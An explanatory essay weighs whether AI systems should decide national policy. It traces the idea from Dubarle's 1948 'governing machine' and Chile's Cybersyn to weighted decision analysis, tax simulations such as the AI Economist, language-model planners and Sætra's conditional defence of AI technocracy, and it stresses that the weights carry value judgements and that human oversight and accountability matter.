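# Should AI decide national policy? The case for and against

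## The proposal and its terms

Algocracy, or government by algorithm, is government in which computer systems make or shape public decisions. The most ambitious proposal is that a computer should settle national policy. It would take in the facts about a country, work out how people normally respond, weigh the options and pick one. Critics object that such a system has no feeling or concern for the people it would govern. The proposal dates from the late 1940s, when hardly any computers existed. It has since become a practical question because of large language models ("models" for short), which are AI systems that are trained on text and can answer questions and draft documents in ordinary language.

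The proposal has four steps. Suppose a government wants to help households with winter fuel bills and is considering a flat payment to every home, a larger payment to poor homes only, or a cap on energy prices.

1. Measure the country. The computer collects incomes, fuel prices, last winter's bills and the condition of the housing.
2. Predict how people will respond. It estimates whether households would turn the heating up, whether the poor would claim what they were due, and whether a price cap would make people put off insulating the loft. One method uses simulated respondents, which are answers that a model generates to stand in for the answers of real people.
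3. Weigh the results. The computer needs an objective, meaning the quantity it has instructions to make as large as possible, such as income or wellbeing. It also needs weights, numbers that say how much each aim or group counts when it compares the options.
4. Choose. The option with the highest score becomes the policy.

Measuring and predicting are factual tasks, at least in principle. Weighing requires a value judgement, because no amount of data on heating can establish how much a pensioner's warm room should count against a taxpayer's fifty pounds.

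### Dubarle's governing machine

On 28 December 1948 the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* published a review of *Cybernetics*, in which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had set out a new science of control and communication in animals and machines. The reviewer was Dominique Dubarle (1907–1987), a Dominican friar and philosopher trained in mathematical logic, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*. Triclot (2010) notes in *La machine à gouverner* that Wiener's book was then only two months old and that almost no machine anywhere deserved to be called a computer.

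Dubarle argued from devices that existed or seemed within reach. Anti-aircraft equipment already predicted where a plane would be when the shell arrived, allowing for a pilot who knew he was under fire, and a machine that played decent chess looked feasible. He suggested that a machine might likewise gather information on production and the market and work out how the situation would most probably develop. He called the fully developed version *la machine à gouverner*, the governing machine, and thought it might one day make up for the failings of politicians and their institutions, for good or ill.

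Wiener's English translation of the passage, in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), differs from the French in an important way. In the original, reprinted in full in *Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by the French campaign group Pièces et main d'œuvre, the machine works from average human psychology and the "mesures qu'il est possible de prendre" at a given moment. Wiener translates these as the quantities that it is possible to measure. The French allows this reading, but *prendre des mesures* is also the everyday phrase for taking steps, in which case the machine forecasts the results of actions a government might take. Triclot reads it this way. In his account, the model includes people's average reactions and the effects of policies, and the government adjusts its actions to the resulting scenarios. This brings the machine much closer to making policy than the forecaster Wiener's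 wording describes. Wiener also left out the "economic phenomena" that Dubarle had named alongside public opinion as regular enough for the machine to handle, so the English sounds rather more like a plan for managing opinion than the French does.

The theory behind the machine was John von Neumann's mathematics of games, in which each player picks a strategy assuming the others are playing well too. Dubarle thought government resembled a game with many players and incomplete rules. A state with the machine would be the shrewdest player on every front and the sole coordinator of everyone else's partial decisions. It could make any other player choose between near-immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, without using violence.

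Dubarle did not expect this soon. The rules of the human game change while people play it, partly because the players react to each result, and this makes predictions unstable. His example was the Gallup poll, which had just got the American presidential election wrong. He thought predictions could become more stable if most people were unaware enough for informed players to exploit them, or were willing to leave the game to a privileged few, but he liked neither condition. He saw them leading to a world state that used deliberate injustice to secure the "statistical happiness of the masses". He advised the teams building cybernetics to take on some serious anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher. In September 1950, as Triclot recounts, he wrote in the review *Esprit* that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

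### Wiener's reply

Wiener quoted the passage in the tenth chapter of his book because he disagreed with it about where the danger lay. He thought the machine was "far too crude and imperfect" to show a thousandth of a human being's independent purpose, so he did not fear it as a future ruler. He feared that a person or a bloc of people would use such machines, "though helpless by themselves", to gain more control over everyone else. He also feared that political leaders might govern without the machine, using techniques as narrow and as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had conceived them. He thought this had already started. No machine made policy on either side of the Cold War, but on both sides what Wiener called "a machine-like group of men" was studying a mechanical technique, the theory of games, for use in the conflict.

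Part of this reply depended on the limits of machines at the time. He wrote that the machine could not "yet" take account of the vast range of probability in human affairs, and engineers have had seventy years since then to improve it. His point about the users has held up better because it does not depend on those limits. If anything, a more capable machine makes that point more pressing, because whoever owns the machine gains more from it.

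Two of his other remarks are relevant to the objective. He distinguished "know-how", the skill of accomplishing purposes, from "know-what", the ability to determine what the purposes should be, and he thought his own country had too little of the latter. He also observed, while discussing chess, that a machine able to learn will keep to the rules only if its builders make them fixed constraints, and that otherwise it may change without warning into a machine that does a quite different task.

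### Chile's early attempt

Chile tried part of the scheme between 1971 and 1973. Salvador Allende's elected socialist government had brought the major mining firms and 68 of the most important industries into the public sector, and was struggling to manage them. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British specialist in applying cybernetics to firms, to ask for advice. The result was Project Cybersyn, named after "cybernetics" and "synergy". Medina's *Project Cybersyn* describes its four parts: a network of telex machines, statistical software on one mainframe computer, an economic simulator and an operations room.

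Cybersyn measured production. State enterprises were to send in daily figures, such as raw materials, output and absent workers. Chilean researchers had to study each enterprise, choose which indicators the software should track and set the range of acceptable values. The software then used Bayesian forecasting, a method that revises its estimates with each new figure, to classify an unusual number as the start of a trend, a lasting jump or a temporary blip. Beer also intended the simulator to let officials try out longer-term policies, but it was still at an early stage in March 1972.

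The rest stayed with people. Beer described the operations room as "a control machine comprising men and artifacts in symbiotic relationship", and he wanted factory workers to build the models of their own plants. Today Cybersyn would be called a decision-support system, software that gathers data, estimates the effects of options, and presents or ranks them for someone who must decide.

Cybersyn was most useful during a truck owners' strike in October 1972, when the government used its telex network to learn which roads were open and to direct fuel, raw materials and trucks to where they were needed most. This had little to do with forecasting. Beer put the traffic at 2,000 messages a day, and Medina credits the network with helping the government to survive. Flores was less hopeful than Beer afterward. He concluded that the system could do nothing about inflation, the lack of foreign credit,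 falling copper prices or the threat of violence. The strike was a response to the government's policies, which is what Dubarle's machine would have had to predict, but Cybersyn's software followed factory output and could not foresee it. Opposition critics called the project a new form of surveillance that would lead to more control and abuse, which is close to what Wiener had feared. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before its parts had worked together for long, so it is weak evidence for either side.

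### How much of the decision the system holds

People who argue about whether computers should "make policy" often have different arrangements in mind. What varies between these is the level of authority, which is how much of a decision the system holds. The fuel-bill example looks like this at each level:

| Level of authority | What the system does | What ministers do |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Reports how many homes each scheme would reach, what it would cost, and who would gain or lose | Compare the schemes and choose one |
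| Recommends | Ranks the schemes and puts one at the top | Accept it, amend it or reject it |
| Decides unless a person objects | Picks a scheme, which takes effect after, say, fourteen days | Stop it within the fourteen days, or let it run |
| Decides alone | Picks a scheme, starts the payments and adjusts them through the winter | Nothing, unless parliament changes the system or switches it off |

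The sharpest division in the table is between recommending and deciding unless a person objects. A recommendation has no effect if ministers ignore it, but a decision that is waiting for objections becomes policy if they do nothing. Delegation means giving a system the power to make a decision that takes effect, so it starts with this second arrangement and doesn't include asking for advice, however often or trustingly ministers do so.

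An AI system's authority is also separate from how much work it does. Agentic AI carries out a series of actions by itself instead of only answering questions. An agentic system might collect energy data, run a thousand simulations and draft the regulations overnight, but it still only informs if ministers make the choice. A formula that raises the payment whenever the gas price passes a threshold decides alone, even though it is a much simpler program.

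Engineers have drawn finer scales, including a widely used one with ten levels. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) added a second dimension by separating the functions that a system can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A government could therefore automate nearly all of its measurement while leaving every choice to people. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, a minister who starts from a ranked list of options is doing a different job from one who has to develop the options, even though both sign the final decision.

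Human oversight is a person's duty and power to check, correct or stop a system's decision. Its usual weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when other evidence should raise doubt. A system's official level of authority may therefore not be its real one. If ministers approve every recommendation without examining it, the system is in practice making the decisions.

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. If a fuel scheme gives nothing to families in rented flats, for example, somebody has to explain why to parliament and perhaps resign. Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind others. Making correct decisions does not make a decision-maker accountable or legitimate. A newly elected government may have the right to introduce a bad fuel scheme, even when someone without that right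 has designed a better one.

### National policy and single cases

National policy sets aims and rules for everyone. "Every household below a certain income receives £300" is a policy. Deciding whether a particular household falls below that income applies the policy to a single case, and much of what governments have automated is this kind of decision.

The two call for different tests. An official or a court can check whether a single decision follows the rule, and the widow can appeal. No such rule determines what a policy should be. Constitutions and budgets set limits, but within them the government could set the income line higher or lower, depending on what it is trying to achieve and for whom. Even if a program applies the £300 rule without a mistake, that is no evidence that it could have chosen the rule. Failures in single cases can still teach us about policy when a national scheme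 produced them, because someone at the top chose to automate the judgement for everybody.

### Three views

Some people argue that AI should decide policy, at least in some fields, if it measures and predicts better than ministers do. Others argue that a system without feeling must not decide, however accurate it is. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made this position well known in the 1970s. A third view is that AI should advise and people should decide, which is how governments usually describe the systems they already use.

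The last two can agree on every row of the table for different reasons. Someone who thinks feeling is irrelevant may want ministers to decide because voters can remove them, while someone who thinks it is essential would still object to a system that voters could remove just as easily.

The views differ first on whether a model can predict how people will respond to a policy that nobody has tried. A poor record there would badly damage the case for delegation but would not affect the objection about feeling. The views also differ on whether a model can balance competing interests without taking sides, and on what models choose when given a policy decision. Human approval matters most to those who want the model only to advise, because their arrangement fails if that approval is only a formality. Accountability and public consent are a problem for anyone who would delegate decisions, since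 a system could predict well and weigh interests fairly but still have no right to set anyone's fuel payment.

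## How a decision-support system reaches a recommendation

A decision-support system follows a fairly standard sequence to produce a ranked list of options. It takes in data about a country, estimates the effects of each option, scores those effects against criteria, weights the criteria, ranks the options, tests how robust the ranking is and reports the result. Software can do nearly all of the arithmetic, but people make choices at every step, and many of those choices are hard to see in the finished recommendation.

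### From data to scores

For the fuel-bill scheme, someone has to choose which winter's bills to use, and whether to count families who heat with oil or pay for heating through their rent. If those families are missing from the records, no later step will add them.

The next part is a model of effects. This is a "model" in the older sense, a set of equations or rules that estimates what would happen under each option. Its builders choose the assumptions, such as how many eligible households will claim. They also decide whether to allow for changes in behaviour and, if so, whether to estimate them from past records, surveys or simulated respondents. Such estimates tend to be optimistic, so *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, requires officials to raise their figures for cost and duration and lower their figures for benefits.

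The system can rank only the options it is given. Officials who follow the Green Book start with a long list and drop the options that fail to meet the proposal's objectives, but they always keep "business as usual" (what would happen without the proposal) as a benchmark. The objectives therefore determine much of the outcome before any scoring starts. If ministers want lower bills this winter, for example, officials would drop even a very good ten-year insulation programme.

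The criteria are the aims that officials use to compare the remaining options. When the aims have no common unit, officials can use multi-criteria decision analysis, which puts every aim on the same numerical scale. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, last updated in May 2024, tells officials to agree the criteria with experts and the people affected, then score the worst option on each criterion 0 and the best 100. Officials also check that an option's performance on one criterion doesn't depend on its performance on another, because the same benefit would then count twice.

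### Weights and the ranking

The usual way to combine the scores is a weighted sum:

score = sum of (weight × criterion score)

This invented example compares three fuel schemes. A high savings score means the scheme costs the Treasury little. The last two columns give each scheme's total under two sets of weights, listed in the order savings, hardship, ease.

| Scheme | Savings | Hardship prevented | Ease of delivery | Total at 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | Total at 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
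|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal payment | 20 | 80 | 90 | 64 | 58 |
| Targeted payment | 80 | 60 | 40 | 62 | 64 |
| Price cap | 40 | 70 | 70 | 61 | 58 |

With the first set of weights, the universal payment scores (0.3 × 20) + (0.5 × 80) + (0.2 × 90), which is 6 + 40 + 18 = 64, and it wins. The targeted payment wins with the second set, although the facts about the country are the same in both columns and the only change is that a tenth of the total weight has moved from hardship to savings.

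Sensitivity analysis means repeating the calculation with different assumptions to find where the answer changes. Suppose ease keeps its weight of 0.2 and savings has weight *w*, which leaves 0.8 − *w* for hardship. The universal payment then scores 82 − 60*w* and the targeted payment scores 56 + 20*w*, so they tie when *w* is 0.325. A minister who raises the weight on savings from 0.30 to 0.35 changes the recommendation from the universal payment to the targeted one. The price cap doesn't win at any value of *w*.

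The scores need the same test. If the universal payment's hardship score were 75 instead of 80, its total under the first weights would fall to 61.5 and the targeted payment would win. Two sensible analysts could easily differ by five points.

The effect of a weight also depends on the range of scores it is applied to. Hardship has the largest weight in the first set, but its scores span only 20 points, so it can separate two schemes by at most 10 points. Savings scores span 60 points and can separate them by up to 18. If an analyst stretched each scale to run from 0 to 100 and left the weights alone, the universal payment would score 70 and the targeted payment 30, which looks like a decisive win. The UK guide addresses this with "swing weights", which participants base on how much the gap between the worst and best options on each criterion matters, rather than on the criterion's general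 importance. In the guide's example, a family choosing a car cares a great deal about safety but should give it a low weight if all the cars are about equally safe.

In the guide's own worked example, a change of weights puts Option C ahead of Option A, by 83 to 82.5. But the guide's tables list Option C's score on the first criterion as 40 in one place and 80 in another, and with 40, Option A stays ahead under both sets of weights. The inconsistency is probably a typing error, but it shows how easily a wrong score could change a recommendation without anyone noticing.

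The fuel example departs from official practice by including savings among the criteria. In the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, analysts total the benefits first and then compare that total with the cost. On hardship and ease alone, still weighted five to two, the universal payment scores about 83, the price cap 70 and the targeted payment 54. Ministers then have to judge whether the extra benefit is worth the extra money, a judgement that was already built into the single table.

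### Cost-benefit analysis

UK officials may use multi-criteria analysis only to narrow a long list of options. They normally assess the shortlist with cost-benefit analysis, valuing as many effects as possible in pounds. They reduce the value of later effects, because people generally prefer benefits sooner and costs later, and then subtract costs from benefits. If they can't price an effect, they report it in words or other units.

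Adding up costs and benefits in pounds treats a pound as worth the same to everybody. That is a value judgement, even though pounds seem more neutral than scores out of 100. Distributional weights count a pound more when it goes to a poorer household. In another invented case, the government moves £100 million from taxpayers to poor households and spends £5 million on administration. Without weights, the benefits are £100 million and the costs are £105 million, so the scheme loses £5 million, as would any cash transfer with the same administrative costs. If a pound to a poor household counts as £1.50, the benefits become £150 million and the scheme gains £45 million. The scheme breaks even at a weight of 1.05, so the choice of weight largely decides the result. Deciding whose values should set the weight is a separate and harder problem.

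The 2026 Green Book gives officials stronger guidance to use such weights where they are relevant, according to Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) discusses the problem that a benefit in one market can pass into another. For example, if a new bus route raises rents, part of poor tenants' gain goes to their landlords, so weighting the whole gain as if poor households kept it would overstate the benefit.

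Under HM Treasury's approach, officials choosing a preferred option should weigh its benefit-cost ratio (benefits divided by costs) alongside risk, effects without a price, and who gains or loses. In its *Green Book Review 2025* (2025), the Treasury rejected fixed pass marks for the ratio and stated that a ratio below one does not automatically mean poor value for money. It also admitted to a continued over-emphasis on these ratios.

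### Tax-benefit microsimulation

Both methods require estimates of who gains and who loses, which tax-benefit microsimulation can supply. Analysts start with a survey of several thousand real households and write the tax and benefit rules as computer code. The program works out each household's income under the present rules and again under the proposed ones. Each surveyed household stands for a known number of similar households, so the analysts can add up the differences to get the cost, the number of losers and the change in poverty.

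A microsimulation can show effects that an average would hide. Suppose the targeted payment gives £300 to every household with less than £20,000 a year. A family on £19,900 that earns £200 more would lose the payment and end up £100 worse off. The microsimulation can count how many families are close enough to the threshold to lose out this way. People choose the survey it uses, which usually misses anyone living in a hostel or care home, and the assumption about how many families will claim.

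The simplest simulation assumes that behaviour stays the same, so it shows only the immediate effects of a reform, before people change their working hours or heating. To estimate later effects, analysts have to add a theory of how people respond. Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, tried to learn those responses by training a program to imitate the choices in household data, then linked it to a model of the whole economy. Its simulated distribution of household spending overlapped with the real one by 94.9%, and its one-year forecasts for 2024 were within 0.8% of actual output and consumption. It was less accurate on changes by individual households, especially in hours worked, and on sudden turns such as the one in 2020. The weakness on hours matters for tax policy, where a reform's effect on hours worked is often the main point of dispute.

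### The AI Economist

In the systems described so far, people write the options and the computer compares them. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) had a program search for the policy. They used reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually comes to favour the actions that earned more.

In the fuller version by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), simulated workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. They differ in building skill, and each is trained to maximise its own utility, which rises with coins (by less for each extra coin) and falls with labour. A second program, the planner, sets income tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. The planner can observe the workers' trades and incomes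 but not their skill.

Training is unstable because the workers and the planner learn together, and a change in either the workers' strategy or the planner's taxes alters what is best for the other. The researchers therefore phased in the costs of labour and then the taxes, and exposed the workers to highly random tax rates before the planner began to optimise.

They also chose the planner's reward. One version multiplied equality by productivity. The other took a weighted average of the workers' utility, which applies the weighted sum to people instead of criteria. Each worker's weight was one divided by income, so a worker with half the income counted twice as much.

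Their main benchmark was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez derived in 2001. For a given income level, it sets the marginal tax rate, meaning the tax on the next pound earned, at

rate = (1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + *a* × *e*)

Here *G* is the value that society places on an extra pound for people above that income, compared with an average person. *a* describes how thinly incomes are spread at the top, and *e*, the elasticity, measures how strongly incomes respond when people keep more of each extra pound. In principle, *a* and *e* are facts, but *G* is a value judgement. If *a* is 2 and *e* is 0.25, figures chosen only for illustration, the tax rate is 50% when *G* is 0.5 and 67% when *G* is zero.

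In a simple economy where everyone makes a single decision, the learned taxes matched those from the Saez formula. In the house-building world, the learned taxes did better. With four workers, they beat the Saez taxes by 8% on income-weighted utility and by 12% on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The comparison was fair because Zheng and colleagues used the elasticity that made the formula perform best. That value was about 3, although an ordinary regression on the simulated data would have estimated 0.87.

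The gap arose largely because the formula treats each worker's response as independent. In the simulation, a higher tax on the most skilled builder led it to buy less wood and stone, which cut the incomes of gatherers far below that tax bracket. The planner still did better than the formula even though high earners bunched their income into some years to pay less tax overall.

It is doubtful how far this carries over to real countries, because four or ten workers on a grid cannot emigrate, vote or hide income. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking of tax systems depends on the welfare objective and on people having no responses beyond the simulated actions. The ranking did change with the objective in the 2021 results, where the Saez tax always beat a stylised US tax on income-weighted utility but often lost to it on equality times productivity.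 Zheng and colleagues wrote that their results were not ready for use as real-world policy, and they could not give an intuitive explanation of the learned schedules. One schedule taxed middle incomes most heavily and the incomes on either side least, which a finance minister would struggle to defend in parliament.

The 2020 paper included a test of the learned taxes with paid human players recruited online. Among simulated workers, the taxes had improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16%. Among the human players, they only matched the Saez tax on that trade-off but did better on income-weighted welfare.

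Later work has not made the simulations much more realistic. The tax experiment in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) still used four workers on a 25-by-25 grid. Other researchers have used a large language model as the planner, with conflicting results. In *TaxAgent* (2025), such a planner beat the Saez taxes in the paper's own simulation. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) claims an improvement over Saez in its abstract, but in its detailed comparison of tax schedules the Saez versions won both times, once by 10%. Those versions had an advantage, because the researchers started the search for them from the language model's own solution. These comparisons mostly show which planner suits a particular simulation.

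### When a large language model does the work

A minister could skip these steps and ask a model which fuel scheme to adopt. The model might produce a fluent, sensible answer that discusses cost, hardship and delivery, without anyone having written down criteria or weights. It can supply weights on request, but there is no guarantee that those weights produced the answer.

This makes sensitivity analysis much harder. An analyst can test a weighted sum by changing one number and repeating the calculation. Testing a model requires rephrasing the question, and the analyst can't easily tell whether a new answer reflects the new priority, the new wording or chance variation between runs.

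The wording of a prompt can greatly affect what a system recommends. Karten and colleagues had a model plan tax rates for a simulated population. One sentence in its prompt told it to explore new rates, and another told it to settle on rates that had worked. With both sentences, the planner reached 84.9% of the best achievable welfare. Without the first it reached 77.9%, and without the second 63.0%, a drop of about a quarter even though no economic facts had changed. However, the model was small, and removing an instruction is a bigger change than rewording one.

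Models do better when they can use a simulator. When Mi and colleagues let a language model test tax options in their simulated economy before choosing, output in 2025 was 8.89% higher than when the model chose directly, and 10.29% higher under an epidemic shock. These gains are in simulated output and don't show who received it.

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for combinations of measures against harms from AI in the media, such as political manipulation. The researchers used the model only to estimate the measures' effects. It rewrote short stories about each harm as if the measures were in force, then scored how much less severe and widespread the harm had become. The researchers rated the cost of each measure themselves, and members of the public rated how much they wanted it. A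 search program then looked for the combinations with the best total under openly stated weights. For political manipulation alone, 31 measures could be combined in just over two billion ways.

With equal weights, the search recommended one or two measures. When only harm counted, it recommended eleven on average. When cost had no weight, two-thirds of the runs included at least one measure that the researchers had judged unworkable. The harm scores are the weakest part. They measure how bad a story seems, and the researchers tuned the model using earlier ratings from people who barely agreed with one another. The researchers call the project a proof of concept, and no policymaker has tried it.

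Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, tested models on a more ordinary task, writing the recommendations at the end of an official report. They collected 493 human-written recommendations from 110 British and American reports on care homes, fostering and child protection, then gave three models the evidence behind each one and asked for a recommendation. Five specialists judged a sample from GPT-4o, which had done slightly better on automatic measures. They rated the sample about 2.8 out of 3 for relevance to the evidence and about 2.5 for how well it matched the human recommendations. They considered 58% to 60% of it actionable, meaning that an agency could put the recommendations into practice.

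GPT-4o dates from 2024 and much stronger models have followed it, so that share is probably out of date. A more important limit is that the test covers drafting but leaves out most of what a decision-support system does. People had already picked out the relevant evidence from reports that averaged more than 7,000 tokens (word fragments), and the model did not have to compare options, estimate their costs or decide who should lose out.

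The wording of the prompt also mattered here, and one written by specialists produced text closer to the human recommendations than a generic one did. Length may explain some of the difference, because the specialists had asked for a concise answer. They had also told the model to leave out its context and rationale, which an official would need in order to check the recommendation.

### Making a recommendation open to inspection

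A user who can see the weights can dispute them, change them and run the ranking again. In the fuel example, the most useful number to print beside the top-ranked scheme is 0.325, the savings weight at which the other scheme overtakes it. The Green Book has officials calculate "switching values" for the same purpose. These measure how far an assumption would have to move before an option stopped being good value.

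Ranges also help avoid false precision. Totals of 64 and 62 look more precise than they are if they rest on a workshop's guess about hardship. The ACT Treasury's *Multi-Criteria Analysis approach*, guidance for the Australian Capital Territory, favours mostly verbal ratings because numerical scores can make an analysis seem more accurate and rigorous than it is. If a report gives the universal payment 58 to 70 and the targeted payment 55 to 68, the minister can at least see that the evidence doesn't establish which is better.

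The report should also list the rejected options and the reasons for dropping them. In the study by Barnett and colleagues, the research team served as the cost panel, and any one member could rule out a measure as unworkable. One measure ruled out this way was a requirement for social media companies to label AI-generated posts. A minister might think labelling was worth trying, but could object only if the report listed it as rejected.

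Finally, each figure and claim needs a source that the user can open. Both models and people can produce a convincing recommendation without evidence. When Edwards and colleagues assembled their collection, they had to leave out human-written recommendations for which the official reports gave no supporting evidence.

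## The case for letting a model decide

A minister with a sound ranking in front of her can still choose the scheme that came third, because her own voters like it or because she misread the table. People who want a model to decide policy would take that freedom away. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Governments make avoidable errors through bias, self-interest and having too much to take in.
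2. A system could make better decisions, judged by standards that the society has agreed on.
3. Those who hold power must use the best method of deciding that is available to them.
4. So they should defer to the system.

The first two premises are factual and the third is moral. None of them requires the system to be perfect. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, the American legal scholars Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue that government already runs on algorithms, loosely defined as procedures that turn information into decisions. Legislatures, courts and agencies all follow such procedures, which often fail and are opaque. Coglianese and Lai conclude that officials should ask whether a digital procedure would work better than the human one it replaces. They add in a shorter essay, *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), that officials need not guarantee a perfect system.

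This comparison also puts a burden of proof on anyone who wants to automate. Coglianese and Lai want officials to check, case by case, that the task suits machine learning and that the change would bring "demonstrable improvements over the status quo". Demonstrating those improvements is the hard part for national policy.

### Sætra's technocracy of AI

In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) sets out a detailed argument for having AI both find policies and put them into effect. Technocracy is rule by experts in science and technology, and here AI would take the experts' place. Sætra starts from three premises. First, a society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, so the first purpose of politics is to find out what those values are. Second, government should carry out whichever policies are best by that standard. Third, AI is better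 than people at finding and enacting the best policies in certain areas of science, engineering, and complex social and economic questions.

He assumed the third premise for the sake of argument. He did not think the AI of 2020 could support such a government, and wrote that the paper could be considered "null and void" until some AI could.

To set aside technical doubts, Sætra imagines a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People give it goals, constraints and information, and it returns policies. In rigorous tests, it reaches the goals much better than human experts do, with no major errors so far, but nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra thinks a society should use a box like this if no human made it. Real AI has makers, mostly for-profit firms, and their ideas and interests can influence its policies. He would therefore give real AI power only under supervision.

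He considers five objections and thinks none of them is fatal:

- **People need politics.** Taking part in politics may be necessary for a good life. Sætra replies that most people take little part now, and that a politics confined to basic values would be easier to understand and join.
- **People must take part for a government to be legitimate.** He replies that they still would, by choosing the society's aims.
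- **Machines have no morality.** He replies that a ban on computers making decisions that affect wellbeing would also rule out brake assist in cars.
- **Nobody can follow the reasoning.** Politicians often can't follow their economists' reasoning either, he replies, and they can judge both by results.
- **Nobody is accountable.** The law could hold the system's producers responsible, or a human council could supervise it.

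The brake-assist reply is the weakest because nobody disputes that a car should brake for a child, whereas policy usually involves conflicting aims.

Sætra's conclusion depends on three conditions. People must be able to monitor the system for bias and unintended effects. They must also have a backup, so that they can step in when it fails or reduce its role if they change their minds. He points to the Covid-19 pandemic, which disrupted many machine-learning models because they had been trained on normal behaviour. Finally, people must keep control of the society's values and direction through a democratic process. This could be the present parliament with a smaller remit, or something with much wider participation. As an example of wider participation, he gives WeBuildAI, in which participants helped design the algorithm for a food-donation transport service. The service became more efficient,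 and people thought its results were fairer. The project shows that ordinary people can help set an algorithm's priorities, though on a much smaller scale than a national budget.

The first condition is hard to reconcile with Sætra's reply about reasoning that nobody can follow. A council that can't follow the reasoning can only watch the results, and the results of a pension reform may take twenty years to appear.

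A deeper problem with the condition about values is that it assumes a country can settle its aims and then treat the rest as a technical matter. This is difficult even in one of Sætra's own examples, in which AI could set speed limits and traffic lights to improve traffic flow while minimising casualties. Beyond a certain point these aims conflict, because roads are safest when traffic barely moves. Somebody has to decide how much delay to accept to prevent one death, and a general commitment to safety and mobility doesn't specify that.

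The same thing happens with winter fuel, where a small change in the weight on savings changed the winning scheme. A public that had voted to "protect the poor and spend carefully" could have meant either weight. Unless voters set the weights in some detail, the system fills them in and makes the value judgements that Sætra wants to leave to people. He accepts that technical questions are also political, which makes it harder to see where the system's authority would stop.

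Sætra has sounded more cautious elsewhere. In the Pondering AI podcast episode *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he said that every government contains some technocracy and some democracy, but that "we should be wary of trying to go all out". In *Opportunities and potential pitfalls of AI-supported democracy*, he also warns that the search for technological solutions to democracy's problems might be futile. He doesn't withdraw his 2020 argument in either remark, and that argument was conditional from the start.

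### The errors that governments make

Plenty of evidence supports the first premise. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai trace errors in public administration to the limits of individual minds, such as poor memory, fatigue and cognitive bias, and to the way groups make decisions. They blame these limits for some major tragedies.

One expensive error came from reading too much into small samples. Among 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania, small schools were unusually common at the top of the results. Findings like this encouraged the Gates Foundation to put about $1.7 billion into creating small schools, and a US government department joined the effort. But small schools were also unusually common at the bottom, as anyone who had checked would have seen. A few very able or struggling pupils can move a small school's average a long way, so its results vary more in both directions.

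Experts make confident mistakes too. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock tested experts' predictions about politics and found that confidence rose with expertise but accuracy did not. He found no field in which experts clearly beat crude rules that extended past trends.

These are errors of bias and overload, and a government can reduce them without giving up any decisions. A program that flagged the small-schools mistake would have been just as useful if it only gave advice. But better advice won't stop a minister from acting in her own interest, since she may understand the analysis perfectly and still fund the bridge in her own constituency. Self-interest is therefore the best reason to let a model decide instead of only advising.

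An AI system would not have to win elections, but this is only partly an advantage, because electoral pressure can be useful as well as harmful. A minister who drops a sound policy because it would lose her the election is protecting her job, but she is also responding to what voters want, which is part of what elections are for.

The comparison should also be with whole institutions, because a test against one tired official would be too easy for a well-designed system. Ministers make mistakes, but officials, opposition parties, courts and newspapers catch some of them, and voters can end a policy by removing the government. Coglianese and Lai's approach implies this comparison, because they count legislative and judicial processes among the human algorithms.

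### What could count as proof

The second premise needs evidence that a system would make better decisions, and there is a good deal of it for predictions. One review covered 136 comparisons of clinicians' judgement with a formula's output. The formula did better in about half, and there was little difference in most of the rest. Researchers can eventually find out which was right in comparisons like these, for example by checking whether a patient relapsed.

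Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, also hold that algorithms generally outperform people, both in forecasting and in decisions "in furtherance of a specified goal". National politics is often a dispute about which goal to specify. Suppose the universal fuel payment leaves fewer people in cold homes but adds to the national debt. Someone who cares most about cold homes and someone who cares most about debt can agree on every figure and still disagree about whether the system did better than the minister would have.

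Even when everyone agrees on the aim, a national policy usually gets only one trial. If the government makes the universal payment this winter, nobody will see how a price cap would have worked in the same winter. A mild January would reduce hardship by itself and make either scheme look good.

Governments have several partial ways around this:

- **Pilots.** The government could try the universal payment in some towns and the targeted payment in others, chosen at random. This would show how households respond. It would not show what a national price cap does to energy suppliers, and no government can pilot a war or a treaty.
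- **Past cases.** Testers could give the system the facts as they stood in 2005 and ask it to choose. They would know what followed from the policy the government adopted, but not what would have followed from the system's alternative. A large language model may also have learned the outcome from its training text.
- **Simulation.** A simulator can run every option through the same winter. Its verdict depends on its own assumptions, however, and so did the AI Economist's success over the Saez tax formula.
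- **A shadow record.** The system could file its forecasts and recommendations before each decision while ministers carried on as usual. After some years the public could check the forecasts. The recommendations that ministers rejected would remain untested.

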